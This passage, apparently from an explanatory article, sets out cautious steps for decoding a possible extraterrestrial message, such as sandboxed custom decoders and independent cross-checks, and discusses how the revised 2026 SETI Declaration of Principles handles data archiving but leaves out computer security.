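Astronomers who receive a message should first keep an untouched copy of the raw recording and work on duplicates. They can then use a strict decoder that stops at the first irregularity, without permanently losing any data. They should begin with the simplest interpretation, such as factoring the number of bits and drawing the result as a grid. Heller's message could be decoded with just a text editor, and two of the people who solved it were junior school students.

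If a grid does not explain the whole message, the next step is to write a small decoder for that message alone, in a memory-safe language, and run it in a sandbox without a network connection. General-purpose viewers are a poor choice because they include decoders for dozens of other formats. For the same reason, Google Project Zero recommends that phones stop using rare decoders on unopened messages. Two teams could also write decoders independently from the same description and compare the pictures. If the pictures differ, at least one team has made a mistake or the description is ambiguous. An emulator for a computer described in the message should come last.

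The revised SETI Declaration of Principles, which replaces the 2010 version, supports the first of these steps. The International Astronautical Federation reports that members of the International Academy of Astronautics' SETI Committee approved it in a vote in December 2025 and January 2026. Garrett, Denning and colleagues report that the academy's Board of Trustees later adopted it. The academy announced the ratification on 5 June (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026).

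The academy's final text, *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), keeps the draft's call for safe and resilient data handling. Like the draft, it has no rule about hostile content. It also does not explain how to decode a message safely. It calls for scientists to store the data in at least two geographically separate repositories where practicable, preferably in open standard formats, and to protect the evidence with tamper-proof records and "precautionary protocols", a term it does not define. Garrett told Cooper and Ejaz that the archiving rules reduce the risk indirectly.

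The academy plans to add best-practice guidelines and set up a permanent subcommittee to advise after a detection. The Declaration lists the kinds of expertise the subcommittee should include, from law and ethics to risk communication, but omits computer security. Garrett has suggested that researchers might study a downloaded program in quarantine, without external network connections, though he thinks there would probably always be some risk that a connection is made.
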